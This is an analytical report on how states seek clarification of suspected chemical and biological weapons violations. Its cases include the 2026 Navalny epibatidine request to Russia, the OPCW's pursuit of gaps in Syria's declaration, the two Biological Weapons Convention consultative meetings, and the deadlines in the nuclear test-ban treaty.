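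In 2025 Ukraine asked the Director-General for an investigation that would do more than identify chemicals. Fernando Arias said in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that the Secretariat was still discussing with Ukraine how it could support Ukrainian investigations.

Arias's difficulty came from the decision the Conference adopted in June 2018. In paragraph 10, the Conference told the Secretariat to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. In paragraph 19, it praised the "added value" of independent investigations in general, which Arias read as a principle rather than an instruction. Under paragraph 20, the Secretariat can lend technical expertise to a state investigating an attack on its own territory, if that state asks. On this reading, OPCW experts can help Ukrainian investigators build a case, but the OPCW cannot name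 an attacker in Ukraine unless the Council or the Conference first decides that it should.

Arias's reading seems right, since the drafters gave a clear order for Syria and could have done the same for every country. Under that reading, Ukraine's own investigators can name Russian units with the OPCW's technical help, but governments that distrust Ukraine may dismiss the result as one-sided. The UK government welcomed the offer of expertise and urged the Council to support it without reservation.

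The main penalties have come from outside the OPCW. In May 2025 the European Union cited the laboratory findings when it imposed sanctions on Russia's radiological, chemical and biological defence troops and on two military research institutes.

### Three African states question Sudan

The first contested answer to a paragraph 4 request in this period came from Sudan, where a civil war had produced allegations of chemical attacks. Mauritania, Chad and Benin asked the Council to obtain clarification from Sudan, and Sudan replied. In July 2025 the Council noted the requests and the replies, and in October it decided to "remain seized" of the matter, meaning that it would keep the subject open.

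The matter was still unresolved in March 2026, when Sudan, the United States and France spoke about it in the Council. Britain complained that the Sudanese government had not released the findings of its own investigation. Arias called the allegations a serious concern, but said nobody had sent the Secretariat a sufficiently substantiated request to do anything more.

Sudan was one of the Council's 41 members that March. The states involved in a challenge inspection cannot vote on whether to stop it, but this rule does not apply to clarification, so Sudan could have voted on whether to have experts examine its own answers.

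### From an accusation to a formal request

Navalny died in an Arctic penal colony on 16 February 2024. Russia said he died of natural causes. Laboratories in five European states found epibatidine in biological samples smuggled out of the country, according to Meduza's *Scientists in five European countries confirmed that Alexey Navalny was killed* (2026). Epibatidine is a nerve toxin first discovered in a South American frog. Arias told the Council that it is more toxic than VX, one of the deadliest nerve agents, and that chemists have been able to make it since the 1990s, when researchers hoped to turn it into a painkiller.

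On 14 February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden published their conclusions and sent them to Arias. Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’* quotes them as saying that the analyses had "conclusively confirmed" the toxin, and that poisoning was "highly likely" to have caused Navalny's death. They inferred the cause of death from the poison's toxicity and the reported symptoms. They held the Russian state responsible because it had a motive, and because having Navalny in custody gave it the means and the opportunity.

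Russia rejected the accusations in a diplomatic note two days later. Reuters' *Russia tells European nations who accuse it of poisoning Navalny* (2026) reports that the Russian foreign ministry demanded concrete data on 18 February. Russia sent further notes on 24 February and 5 March, so it had formally denied the accusations three times before it received a formal question.

The five states made their request on 5 March, in a French note verbale to the Council's chair. They wanted Russia to explain four things, which France (2026) read out to the Council the following week:

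- how somebody had administered epibatidine to Navalny while he was in a state prison
- what Russia had done to identify those who had obtained, handled and administered it
- how long Russia had been running a chemical weapons programme based on epibatidine
- why it had not declared that programme

The chair, Thomas Schieb, was Germany's ambassador, and Germany was one of the five. He forwarded the request to Russia the same day. His nationality made little difference at this point, because the Council has to forward any such request. It would matter more if the chair had to decide whether a question was fair or an answer was complete.

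### Does the Convention cover a frog toxin?

Russia's first argument was that the OPCW should not discuss the case because epibatidine and similar toxins fall under a separate treaty, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention. Its ambassador, Vladimir Tarabrin, said these toxins "cannot be a subject of discussion within the OPCW" (Meduza's *Russia formally rejects Navalny poisoning allegations*).

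Under Article II, whether a toxic chemical is a chemical weapon depends on its purpose, not its origin, so the definition does not support him. Arias pointed this out in a letter to the five states on 2 March. Schedule 1 of the treaty confirms it by listing ricin, which comes from castor beans, and saxitoxin, which comes from marine algae. Neither could be listed if natural toxins fell outside the Convention.

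Tarabrin was right that the biological treaty also covers toxins, and the five states had themselves said that Russia might have broken it. But the same act can violate both that treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Russia may also have had a practical reason to prefer the biological treaty, which has no organisation like the OPCW to receive complaints.

Russia soon undercut its own argument in a speech to the Council in March (Tarabrin, 2026, *Выступление постоянного представителя Российской Федерации при ОЗХО В.Е.Тарабрина*). To argue that Russia was not the only possible source of epibatidine, the ambassador said that American and British researchers had devised about 50 ways of synthesising it, and that companies in several Western countries sold it. But a toxin that chemists synthesise and companies sell by catalogue is plainly a chemical.

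### Did the questions leave room for an innocent answer?

Russia made a better objection to the questions themselves. In a right of reply, Tarabrin said that the five states had openly accused Russia without evidence and were demanding that it confess to both a murder and a secret weapons programme, instead of seeking clarification, which is the purpose of paragraph 4. He called this a deliberate provocation and an abuse of the Convention.

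This was a fair description of the last two questions, because a government that has no epibatidine programme cannot say how long it has been running one. The samples suggest that somebody had a small amount of the toxin, which could have come from a state laboratory or, if Tarabrin was right about its availability, from a commercial supplier. They do not prove that a programme exists. Speaking for Germany, Korczynski (2026) nevertheless told the Council in *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski* that Navalny's death revealed a second undeclared Russian programme besides Novichok. That may be true, but one poisoning is not enough evidence to establish it.

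The objection does not justify refusing the whole request. Russia could have answered the second question without admitting anything, by saying who had investigated the death, whom they had interviewed and what the post-mortem had found. The five states, like the 45 in 2021, could also ask for clarification even if they had already reached a conclusion.

The five states would have done better to ask whether any Russian institute had made, bought or studied epibatidine since the treaty took effect, in what quantities and for what purpose. Those questions would have allowed for lawful medical research and made a false answer easier to expose. Russia had also rejected the milder questions of 2021, so the wording probably made little difference to its reply, though it may have mattered more to governments that had not yet taken a side.

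Russia also objected to how the evidence behind the questions was presented. It complained that the five states had not said who took the samples, where and how, or how the samples reached the laboratories, and had not released the test results. In another speech that week, Tarabrin said that the accusers had shown no chain of custody (a record of everyone who has handled a sample). He also suggested that someone might have added synthetic epibatidine while the material was in the West.

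The five states did not have to enclose evidence, and they may well have been protecting whoever smuggled the samples out. The missing records still weakened their case with outsiders. Other governments had to trust five allied states on the chain of custody, which visiting OPCW experts had checked in Ukraine. Still, all five would have had to take part in a fabrication or be deceived by it. Russia was best placed to produce competing evidence because its officials had the body first.

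New Zealand (2026) backed the request and criticised Russia for answering questions with more questions. Tarabrin had just done this when he repeated that Russia was still waiting for Western governments to reveal the name and formula of the poison they had found in 2020. Russia also used the session to reopen the Salisbury case, after circulating a new note and holding a briefing on it. Three months earlier, a British public inquiry had concluded that Russia was responsible for Dawn Sturgess's death.

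### The clock in practice

Tarabrin promised that Russia would answer within the treaty's deadline. OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026) dates the reply to 13 March, two days before the deadline.

| Step | Treaty's limit | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Council forwards the request | 6 March | 5 March |
| Russia answers | 15 March | 13 March |
| The Council forwards the answer | 24 hours after receiving it | The chair's covering note has the date 13 March |
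| The asking states may seek a special session of the Conference | After 60 days, on 4 May | France wrote to the Council on 4 May |

The formal steps thus took about as long as the drafters intended. The only timing problem was that some governments did not wait for the answer. During the Council debate, the Netherlands said that Russia had failed to give any credible explanation. It counted the request of 5 March among those Russia had not answered properly, although Russia still had time to answer it. Russia had been just as impatient with Britain in 2018.

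Russia wrote to the Technical Secretariat on 18 March, five days after answering the Council. The Secretariat replied on 30 March and published both notes in OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. NV/ODG-809/26* (2026) for the Council's next session. This exchange took place alongside the clarification procedure. Article IX sets no timetable for correspondence between a questioned state and the Secretariat, and it has no provision for such correspondence to pause the 60-day period.

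France's next letter was dated 4 May, exactly 60 days after the request, which was almost certainly not a coincidence. OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026), the covering note, presents the letter as a follow-up to the paragraph 4 request and to Russia's reply. It does not mention paragraph 7, which governs special sessions of the Conference. France was more likely keeping the matter before the Council, and perhaps marking the end of the 60-day period, than calling for a session.

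### What the Council added, and what it would have taken to go further

The five states went through the Council, so the answer they received was also addressed to its 41 member governments. The Council debated the request, with New Zealand, the Czech Republic, China and Iran all speaking, and decided on 13 March to keep the matter under consideration. The 45 states that made a request in 2021 had already publicized it themselves, but no OPCW body had a formal duty to obtain an answer for them.

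Arias sent the OPCW's clear statement that epibatidine falls under the Convention in response to the five states' letter of 14 February, before they invoked paragraph 4, so the statement did not result from the Council route. Governments with a legal question about the treaty's scope may therefore get a quicker and more useful reply by writing to the Director-General.

Germany had hoped that the Council would be "instrumental in clarifying" the case, which would have required it to do more than pass on letters. A group of experts might have compared the five laboratories' results and examined any medical records Russia supplied, but the Council would probably have needed 28 votes to appoint one.

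The supporters were far short of the 28 votes they needed. In March 2026 the Council included ten members of the European Union, as well as Ukraine and North Macedonia, which had joined the Union's statement on the case. Britain and New Zealand brought the total to 14. Votes from the United States, Japan and South Korea would have raised it only to 17. Russia had lost its seat and could speak only as an observer.

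The asking states could not have obtained a special session of the Conference either, for a similar reason. A session needs the support of 65 states. The European Union's statement had the support of 38, made up of its 27 members and 11 other states, and Britain, New Zealand, Australia and Canada bring the total to 42. The asking states might have found more supporters if they had tried, since 55 states had joined the last joint statement on Navalny's first poisoning, but they would still have been ten short.

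There is no public record of the Council setting up an expert group under Article IX, or of the Council or the Conference holding a special session under the article's clarification procedure. Two meetings in 2018 came close. The Council met about Salisbury in April, but Russia had called for that meeting and no state had sent a paragraph 4 request. The Conference held a special session in June, but it dealt with who should identify the attackers in Syria, not with an unanswered question from one state to another.

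### From the July session to the November Conference

The five states and their allies turned again to sanctions. RFE/RL (2026) reported that by early July 2026 Britain had sanctioned people and organisations it accused of developing Novichok and epibatidine, including the director of Russia's State Research Institute of Organic Chemistry and Technology, and that the European Union had sanctioned six more Russians over Navalny's poisoning. These measures needed no votes at the OPCW. Unlike the questions of 5 March, they also named particular institutes, so the five could now have sent Russia a much more precise request.

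The Council met from 7 to 10 July and from 6 to 9 October, by which time Sabrina Dallafior had succeeded Arias as Director-General. Neither session is known to have led to an expert group, and there has been no public sign of a further formal answer from Russia. The OPCW continued to treat toxins as part of its work. In October it invited African scientists to apply for a fellowship in analysing biological toxins, according to the list in the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents*.

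At the annual Conference in November, Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to regain a seat on the Council. It won 46 votes and lost to Poland and Estonia, according to UNN's *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ* (2026). The first defeat was in November 2023, a month after the questions about tear gas, although the invasion of Ukraine probably lost Russia far more votes than any clarification request. Two days after the report of the vote, Tarabrin accused Ukraine's supporters of trying to hide its use of poisonous chemicals against Russians (RIA Novosti's *Спонсоры Киева пытаются скрыть преступления, заявил постпред России в ОЗХО* (2026)).

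## How were the gaps in Syria's chemical weapons declaration pursued?

Experts from the OPCW's Technical Secretariat pursued the gaps for more than ten years through direct talks with the Syrian government, outside Article IX. By December 2024, when Bashar al-Assad's government fell, they had raised 26 issues and resolved seven. Inspectors working with the new government have since found weapons that Assad's government never declared.

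### Why Syria joined, and what it declared

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. Van Ham and colleagues give estimates ranging from 281 to 1,729 deaths. Western governments threatened to bomb Syria, but Russia and the United States agreed at the last minute on a plan to remove its chemical weapons. Syria acceded to the Convention on 14 September. Trapp calls this coercive compliance, because Syria joined under pressure and not because it had decided that disarmament was in its interest. A government that joins under pressure has a motive to declare only what its opponents already know about.

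On 27 September the OPCW Executive Council gave Syria seven days to add to the information it had already supplied, although the Convention would not take effect for Syria until 14 October. Syria submitted its formal declaration on 23 October, according to the OPCW-UN Joint Mission in Syria, which oversaw the removal of the weapons. Ships carried mustard agent and precursors out of the port of Latakia between January and June 2014, and other countries destroyed the chemicals. Syria declared 27 production facilities in all, and the Secretariat had verified their destruction by July 2018.

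The September 2013 decision also let any State Party name a further site that it believed had been part of the Syrian programme. The Secretariat then had to inspect the site as soon as possible, unless the Director-General thought the inspection unwarranted or consultations had already resolved the matter. Trapp points out that this power went well beyond a challenge inspection, since the Council could not vote to stop it. No state had used it by 2019, when he was writing, and none is known to have used it since.

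### Questions from the Secretariat

By early 2014 several governments doubted that Syria had declared everything. That April the Director-General set up the Declaration Assessment Team, a group of Secretariat experts from several disciplines, to discuss the gaps with Syrian officials. (A separate fact-finding mission looked into new reports of chemical attacks.) The Convention does not provide for such a team. According to Trapp, the Director-General consulted key governments informally, relied on the general authority of the office, and obtained Syria's consent. The Council later endorsed the team, but neither the Council nor the States Parties ever negotiated terms of reference for it.

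The team compared the declaration with other information it had gathered about the programme. When it found a mismatch, it raised the matter with the Syrian National Authority, the government office that deals with the OPCW, and discussed it with Syrian experts at technical meetings. It could ask for documents, interview people who had worked in the programme, visit sites and take samples. Syria might then explain the mismatch or amend its declaration to include what it had left out. The Secretariat counted the issue as resolved if it was satisfied with the answer. Otherwise the issue stayed open, and the Director-General kept reporting the number of open issues to the Council and, through the United Nations Secretary-General, to the Security Council.

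The exchanges were frequent at first. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, counted five rounds of consultation in 2014. According to the OPCW's web page *Declaration Assessment Team*, the team made 25 visits to Syria in all, held more than 150 technical meetings, interviewed more than 70 people and collected more than 160 samples. The team obtained just over 100 documents, very few for a programme that had run for four decades at dozens of places.

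Even so, Syria made some large admissions in response to the questions. It declared or acknowledged another production facility, four more research and development facilities, research on five more chemical agents, and several thousand munitions. It also admitted to significant amounts of undeclared agent, and said it had used up large quantities of precursors and munitions in tests. By September 2021 it had amended its declaration 17 times, according to Al-Bab (2021), a website on Middle Eastern politics.

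Russia and some other states saw nothing suspicious in this. Notte (2020), in *Russia and Ongoing Challenges to the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports that they saw compliance as a process and additions to a first declaration as routine. This view has some merit, since almost a third of first declarations had not arrived by the end of 1999, often because governments had not understood what they had to declare or lacked the staff to prepare it. But a state is unlikely to leave out a weapons factory and several thousand munitions by mistake. Notte herself thought that after 23 rounds of consultation Syria needed to provide answers rather than stall.

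### The factory that Syria said it had never used

Syria denied that it had ever used one facility to produce chemical weapons. The OPCW replied that samples and other evidence pointed to the production of nerve agents there, their loading into weapons, or both (Al-Bab, 2020). The published report did not name the facility. The journalist Colum Lynch, who had seen a confidential report by the OPCW team, had earlier described two sites at the centre of such disputes, including an underground facility on the outskirts of Damascus.

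This question suited technical staff because Syria had made a specific claim about a particular place, which chemical analysis could contradict. Laboratories could do less in the Salisbury and Navalny cases, where the main dispute was over who had used the poison.

But the samples were not enough to complete the declaration. If Syria had made nerve agent at the facility, the OPCW also needed to know which agent, how much, and what had happened to it. It could have learned this from production records and the people who had worked there, but the Syrian government controlled access to both. The team could show that Syria's answer was probably wrong but could not make Syria give a better one. The issue was still open in November 2020, more than six years after the team began work.

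### Ninety days to answer everything

The Council set a deadline only after OPCW investigators had blamed Syria for chemical attacks. In April 2020 the team that identifies attackers in Syria found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin twice and chlorine once at Ltamenah in March 2017. Syria had supposedly given up all its chemical weapons by then, so the finding also implied that its declaration was incomplete.

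On 9 July 2020 the Council used its power under paragraph 36 of Article VIII to request that, within 90 days, Syria declare the facilities where it had made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah, declare all the chemical weapons it still had, and resolve every outstanding issue in its first declaration. The request needed 28 votes to pass, and The Trench gives the vote as 29 to 3, with 9 abstentions.

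The Director-General wrote to Syria's deputy foreign minister on 20 July to explain the obligations and offer help. The 90-day deadline passed on 7 October. A week later, the Director-General reported in the OPCW's *Implementation of EC-94/DEC.2 on Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2020) that Syria had not answered the letter and had completed none of the three measures. Syria kept up what Notte calls "pro-forma engagement" with the Declaration Assessment Team, so it could still point to the talks as a sign of cooperation while ignoring the deadline.

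In April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to use Article XII to suspend some of Syria's rights. Syria could no longer vote in the Conference or the Council, stand for election to the Council, or hold office in either body (Quinn and Masterson, 2021, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*). It could still attend meetings and submit papers, and all its obligations remained in force.

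Notte had predicted that such measures would be largely symbolic. In September 2021, Al-Bab argued that the suspension had instead made Syria cooperate even less. The suspension may have made things worse, but Syria had already ignored the Council's request for nine months. Syria had risked air strikes over its chemical weapons, so it was unlikely to disclose them to regain its vote at the OPCW.

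### What the new government opened up

After Assad fell, the new authorities accepted all the OPCW's mandates in Syria, including the one to identify attackers. Inspectors began visiting sites in March 2025, and that June the Secretariat moved the team's work to its Office of Special Missions.

The problem soon proved bigger than the list of open issues suggested. According to the OPCW Director-General's report of 24 May, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, but the Secretariat now had information that more than 100 others might have been involved. By that date inspectors had visited more than 20 locations. Samples from buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that the undeclared munitions inspectors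 found in May included rockets similar to those fired at Ghouta.

The new government also handed over records. Inspectors received 34 sealed boxes of papers in January 2026 and another three in March. By October Syria had submitted about 100,000 documents, according to the state news agency (Jeles 2026, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*). Even if that count is generous, the Assad government provided only a tiny fraction of that number in a decade.

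Cooperation left some problems unresolved. In January 2026 inspectors visited the Aleppo area, where 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a location Syria had reported to the Secretariat. The Syrian army opened an investigation, but the Secretariat was still waiting for the findings in May. Inspectors also had to leave the country in March because of threats in the region, and no new team went to the undeclared sites until May.

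On 15 June 2026 the Syrian government amended the declaration to add facilities, munitions, materials and storage sites that Assad's government had left out. In August OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs found in May. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* that this was the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014. In early November inspectors identified what they believed was equipment for producing or using chemical weapons.

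### Rights restored with 19 issues open

The 2021 decision allowed Syria's rights to be restored only after the Director-General reported that Syria had completed all three measures from July 2020. As of 24 May 2026, Syria had completed none of them.

The Conference had already let the Council bypass this condition. In the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (November 2025), it allowed the Council to restore the rights "taking into account any progress made", and stated that the decision set no precedent. On 9 July 2026, exactly six years after setting the 90-day deadline, the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. Qatar had proposed the decision, and 66 other states co-sponsored it.

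Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR), writes in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that 19 of the 26 issues were still open on 29 June, ten days before the vote. That figure is very probably right. The OPCW gave the same count on 24 May, and the amended declaration arrived only two weeks before 29 June, which left little time to check it and close an issue. An earlier SNHR article described all 26 issues as unresolved in October 2024, but 26 was the total ever raised.

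| Date | Issues raised since 2014 | Resolved | Still open | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Not given | Not given | 20 | Al-Bab |
| Before the change of government in December 2024 | 26 | 7 | 19 | OPCW |
| 24 May 2026 | 26 | 7 | 19 | OPCW |
| 29 June 2026 | 26 | 7 | 19 | Abdulghany |

The number of open issues did not change between the last two governments, although inspectors had in the meantime found buried agents, bombs and evidence of more than 100 possible sites. The number is therefore a poor measure of how much remains unknown. Each issue is something the Secretariat had reason to ask about, from a missing page to a missing stockpile, so the count leaves out places that nobody suspected.

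Restoring the rights early was reasonable. The new government had not hidden the weapons and may not know the answers to some of the questions. If it had to wait until every issue was closed, it would be punished for its predecessor's secrecy and have less reason to keep helping. But the new test is much looser. Assad's government could also have claimed progress, since it had amended its declaration 20 times by October 2024. The two governments differed in how far they opened their sites and records, and the Council had to judge that for itself. The states that wrote the clause about precedent presumably saw that another government under suspension might ask for the same treatment.

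### What an Article IX request could have added

The Declaration Assessment Team was right on the main question, whether Syria's former government was withholding information. Fernando Arias, then Director-General, said in May 2026 that the discoveries confirmed what the Secretariat had been saying since 2014 (Arab News, *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*). The team also kept a continuous record while governments quarrelled about Syria, and its successors could put the same questions to officials who were willing to answer.

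No clarification request under Article IX has produced a record like the one on Syria. The OPCW's *Report of the 110th Session of the Executive Council* (2025) shows that the Council considered both Syria and Sudan in October 2025. On Syria, it had three progress reports from the Director-General and another report on the team's work. On Sudan, about which Chad, Mauritania and Benin had invoked Article IX, it had two diplomatic notes from Chad and statements by four delegations.

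The team's weakness was its dependence on Syrian consent. Trapp adds that without agreed terms of reference, the team could do only what Syria, and later Russia, would support, and was exposed to accusations of bias and poor procedure. Terms of reference could not have made an unwilling government hand over its files, but they would have helped with the accusations. For example, they could have set how long Syria had to answer, what evidence would close an issue, and when the team should take an unanswered question to the Council.

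A clarification request would have set a deadline from the start. Once the samples contradicted Syria's account of the factory, a government could have asked through the Council which nerve agent Syria had made there, how much, and where it was. Syria would have had to answer within ten days, and every State Party would have known about the request. The request would not have needed a vote, whereas the July 2020 deadline needed 28 votes and came six years after the team began work. The Convention would have allowed the team to continue its visits in the meantime.

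Syria would probably have answered an Article IX request with a denial or not at all, judging by how it treated the 90-day deadline. Either outcome would still have been useful, because a precise denial could be compared with the samples, and silence would have been an easily proven breach of Article IX. But a request would not have replaced the team, because the experts whom the Council can appoint under Article IX have no right to visit a site, and the case against Syria's account rested partly on samples that the team had gathered in person.

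Only the 2013 power to name a site for inspection, or a challenge inspection, could have got inspectors into a disputed building without the Assad government's agreement. Trapp reports that states thought the Convention's formal investigations too politically risky. Syria was also at war, so inspectors would have needed safe passage from the government they were investigating. A state also had to know which site to name. An inspection might well have settled the argument about the factory, but it would probably not have led to the munitions discovered in 2026, which were at undeclared locations in northern coastal and central Syria.

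## Have similar procedures in other weapons treaties settled doubts?

Similar procedures in other weapons treaties have not publicly settled doubts. States have held two consultative meetings under the Biological Weapons Convention, and both ended without an agreed finding. The treaty banning nuclear tests has a much faster procedure, with answers due in 48 hours, but nobody has been able to use this procedure because the treaty is not in force.

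### A meeting within 60 days

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, no Executive Council and no binding declarations. Under Article V, states promise to consult one another and cooperate in solving "any problems" with the treaty. Article V is broader than Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention because a state can invoke it without having a doubt about compliance, but weaker because it sets no deadline for an answer. Under Article VI, a state that finds a breach can complain to the UN Security Council.

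Article V does not mention a meeting. In 1980 Sweden proposed a council of experts to assess what states said in consultations, and this led to the procedure states adopted at review conferences in 1986 and 1991. A government sends a request for a meeting to the depositaries, the three governments that keep the treaty's official text (Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). The depositaries must hold an informal meeting within 30 days to make arrangements, and the formal consultative meeting must open within 60 days of the request, according to the time limits quoted in *Cuba BW allegations* (Guthrie, 1997), an article in VERTIC's newsletter.

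A single state can call this meeting, whereas a special session of the chemical treaty's Conference needs the support of 65 states. Even so, states had held only two of these meetings by May 2024, according to Chalmers and Wingo.

### Cuba's crop pest

In April 1997 Cuba accused the United States of attacking its crops with insects. An American plane had crossed the island on 21 October 1996, with permission, on its way from Florida to Grand Cayman. The pilot of a Cuban airliner reported that it was releasing a substance. The US State Department used the plane to spray herbicide on drug crops, so it had spraying equipment. On 18 December Cuba found signs of *Thrips palmi*, a crop-eating insect from Asia, in the region under the flight path. Cuba had never recorded the insect before, and its scientists estimated that the insect had arrived around the time of the flight.

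The United States replied that the pilot had released smoke so that the airliner's crew would see the plane, and that the spray tank was full of fuel for the long journey. It later produced the flight manifest and the aircraft's specifications. It also suggested that strong winds, travellers or trade could have brought the insects.

Cuba was not satisfied, and at the end of June it asked Russia to convene a meeting, according to The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022). The meeting opened in Geneva on 25 August, within the 60-day limit. The BWC meeting's *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997) lists 81 States Parties and three states that had signed but not ratified.

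After three days the chairman, British ambassador Ian Soutar, said that the flight and the infestation had both clearly happened but that the meeting could not establish a causal link between them. According to a news report archived by the Federation of American Scientists, the delegates saw no need for a field investigation. Some states thought the doubt was unresolved. Others argued that Cuba and the United States had met their obligation to consult simply by holding the meeting.

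Soutar and six vice-chairmen, including a Russian and an Iranian, continued the consultations until the end of the year and invited written observations from all participants. Their final report reached no "definitive conclusion", which they attributed to the technical complexity of the subject and the passage of time. Only North Korea judged that the United States had broken the treaty, and Cuba took no further action.

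Cuba's evidence was thin. It showed that the insects appeared in the right place at roughly the right time, while the American account explained both the visible cloud and the contents of the tank. But the United States never got a formal finding in its favour. The 60-day limit did little to prevent the delay, because it runs from the request and not from the event. The meeting opened ten months after the flight, when nobody could check what had been in the tank.

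### Russia's questions about Ukrainian laboratories

Russia requested the second meeting on 29 June 2022, four months after invading Ukraine. It objected to laboratory projects in Ukraine that the US Department of Defense funded. The projects were based on a 2005 agreement with Ukraine's health ministry, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Questions for the United States regarding compliance with obligations under Article IV* (2022).

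In a working paper circulated by the United Nations (2022), Russia claimed to have more than 2,000 pages of documents showing research on dangerous pathogens in 46 laboratories. It submitted 184 pages of scans with its questions. It argued that one institute held more strains of cholera and anthrax than peaceful work required, and that research on migratory birds and bats as carriers of disease was not peaceful. It also cited a 2015 American patent for a drone that releases mosquitoes.

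None of this shows that anyone had made a weapon. Public health laboratories keep dangerous strains and study animals that carry disease, and a patent does not prove that its owner built the device. The United States and Ukraine brought scientists and lawyers to explain the projects and pointed to very similar Russian research and patents. The two countries did not answer every question, but Chalmers and Wingo judge that they addressed every area of concern. Of the 23 papers Russia submitted, 13 were versions of its original questions.

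Britain convened the meeting because the other two depositaries were parties to the dispute. Britain was hardly neutral either, since its ambassador, Liddle, delivered a national statement that the British government described as debunking Russia's claims (Liddle, 2022, *Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Article 5 Formal Consultative Meeting, September 2022*). The participants elected a Hungarian ambassador as chair.

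According to the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022), 89 States Parties attended, along with Syria, which had signed but not ratified. They met in private and kept no summary records. The meeting opened on 26 August, 58 days after the request, but the states did not elect a chair or hear Russia's case until 5 September. States can easily meet a deadline for opening a meeting by holding one formal session. Forty-two states gave their views, and the report records that "no consensus was reached" on the outcome.

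Russia and seven other countries then declared that the questions remained unresolved. The United States said that this statement had been circulating before the meeting began. In October Russia asked the Security Council to investigate, a request that Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, calls unprecedented. Only the United States, Britain and France voted against the proposal, although Lentzos writes that Council members did. The ten non-permanent members abstained, and only China voted with Russia. The proposal needed nine votes to pass, so it would have failed even without a veto.

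### Did the meetings contain the disputes?

Chalmers and Wingo think the two meetings focused and contained the disputes without resolving them. Cuba's case supports this. The consultations had a fixed end date, 31 December 1997, and a group drawn from each side's friends agreed that the procedure was fair. After that, Cuba would have struggled to justify taking the matter further. It may also have already achieved its aim, which Chalmers and Wingo suspect was partly political.

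Russia's case supports it less well. Chalmers and Wingo write that the end of the 2022 consultative meeting seemed to dampen interest in pursuing the matter within the treaty, but that Russia repeated its accusations in plenary at every later meeting up to the time of their study. According to The Trench's *The BTWC Confronting False Allegations And Disinformation*, Russia also stopped the review conference at the end of 2022 from mentioning the consultative meeting in its final document, although Russia had called that meeting.

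An accuser can therefore keep making its allegation after the end date, but other governments can treat the matter as closed. In December 2023 the United States declared the consultation "completed and closed". No government could say that about the exchange over Navalny's first poisoning, because each side could send another note whenever it liked.

Neither meeting's report records a vote, although the 1991 rules allow one if efforts to reach consensus fail. A vote could have produced a majority verdict, but the losing side would not have accepted it. No public formal request under the chemical or biological treaty appears to have led to a finding that both sides accepted.

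Two meetings in half a century are very little evidence, and both were unusual because the accuser had a long quarrel with the United States. The public record also probably makes consultation look less successful than it is, because a government that gets a good answer in private has no reason to summon 80 others to Geneva. Chalmers and Wingo recommend discreet talks for most doubts.

### Two days to explain an explosion

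The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, but it takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) reports that eight of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it, and that Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The test ban treaty's negotiators used the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model but made the deadlines much shorter. The Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) gives a state 48 hours to answer a question sent directly by another state. A government can also ask through the treaty's Executive Council, which would have 51 members. The Council has 24 hours to forward the question, the other state has 48 hours to answer, and the Council has another 24 hours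 to pass the answer on, for a total of 96 hours.

| Step | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to a direct question | 10 days | 48 hours |
| Exchange through the Council | 12 days | 96 hours |
| Council vote on an inspection | Within 12 hours; 31 of 41 votes stop it | Within 96 hours; 30 of 51 votes approve it |
| Length of an inspection | 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more | 60 days, with a possible extension of 70 |

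The test-ban Council must also tell all other States Parties about both the question and the answer, while the chemical treaty requires its Council to tell them only about the question.

The deadlines are short because the evidence disappears. The CTBTO's *On-site inspection* explains that an underground explosion causes aftershocks, which become rarer every day, and that some of the most telling radioactive elements decay quickly. Inspectors must therefore reach the country within six days of the request.

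Evidence can disappear while a government seeks clarification. Xenon-133, a radioactive gas that nuclear explosions produce, has a half-life of about five days. If a government requested an inspection on the day of the explosion, a little under half of the gas would remain when the inspectors arrived six days later. If it first took 96 hours to seek clarification through the Council, only about a quarter would remain. If it first went through a 12-day exchange like the chemical treaty's, less than a tenth would remain. The same reasoning would apply to other evidence that disappears on a schedule, such as computer logs that a company routinely deletes.

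A two-day deadline is also more realistic here because the question is narrow. A government should know fairly quickly whether it set off an explosion at a particular place and time, whereas questions about a chemical factory may involve years of purchase records. Inspectors have much more time on site than chemical weapons inspectors do, because they may need to search for traces deep underground and can ask the Council for permission to drill.

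### Must a state ask before it sends inspectors?

The negotiators disagreed about this for three years. Israel, India and Pakistan were among those who wanted consultation to be mandatory and to come before the Council considered an inspection. Some states also wanted technical experts to assess the answer first. Others objected that this would use up the time in which inspectors could still find evidence, or suggested consulting and preparing for an inspection in parallel. According to an internal summary from late in the talks, most delegations would accept mandatory consultation if it did not unduly delay the inspection.

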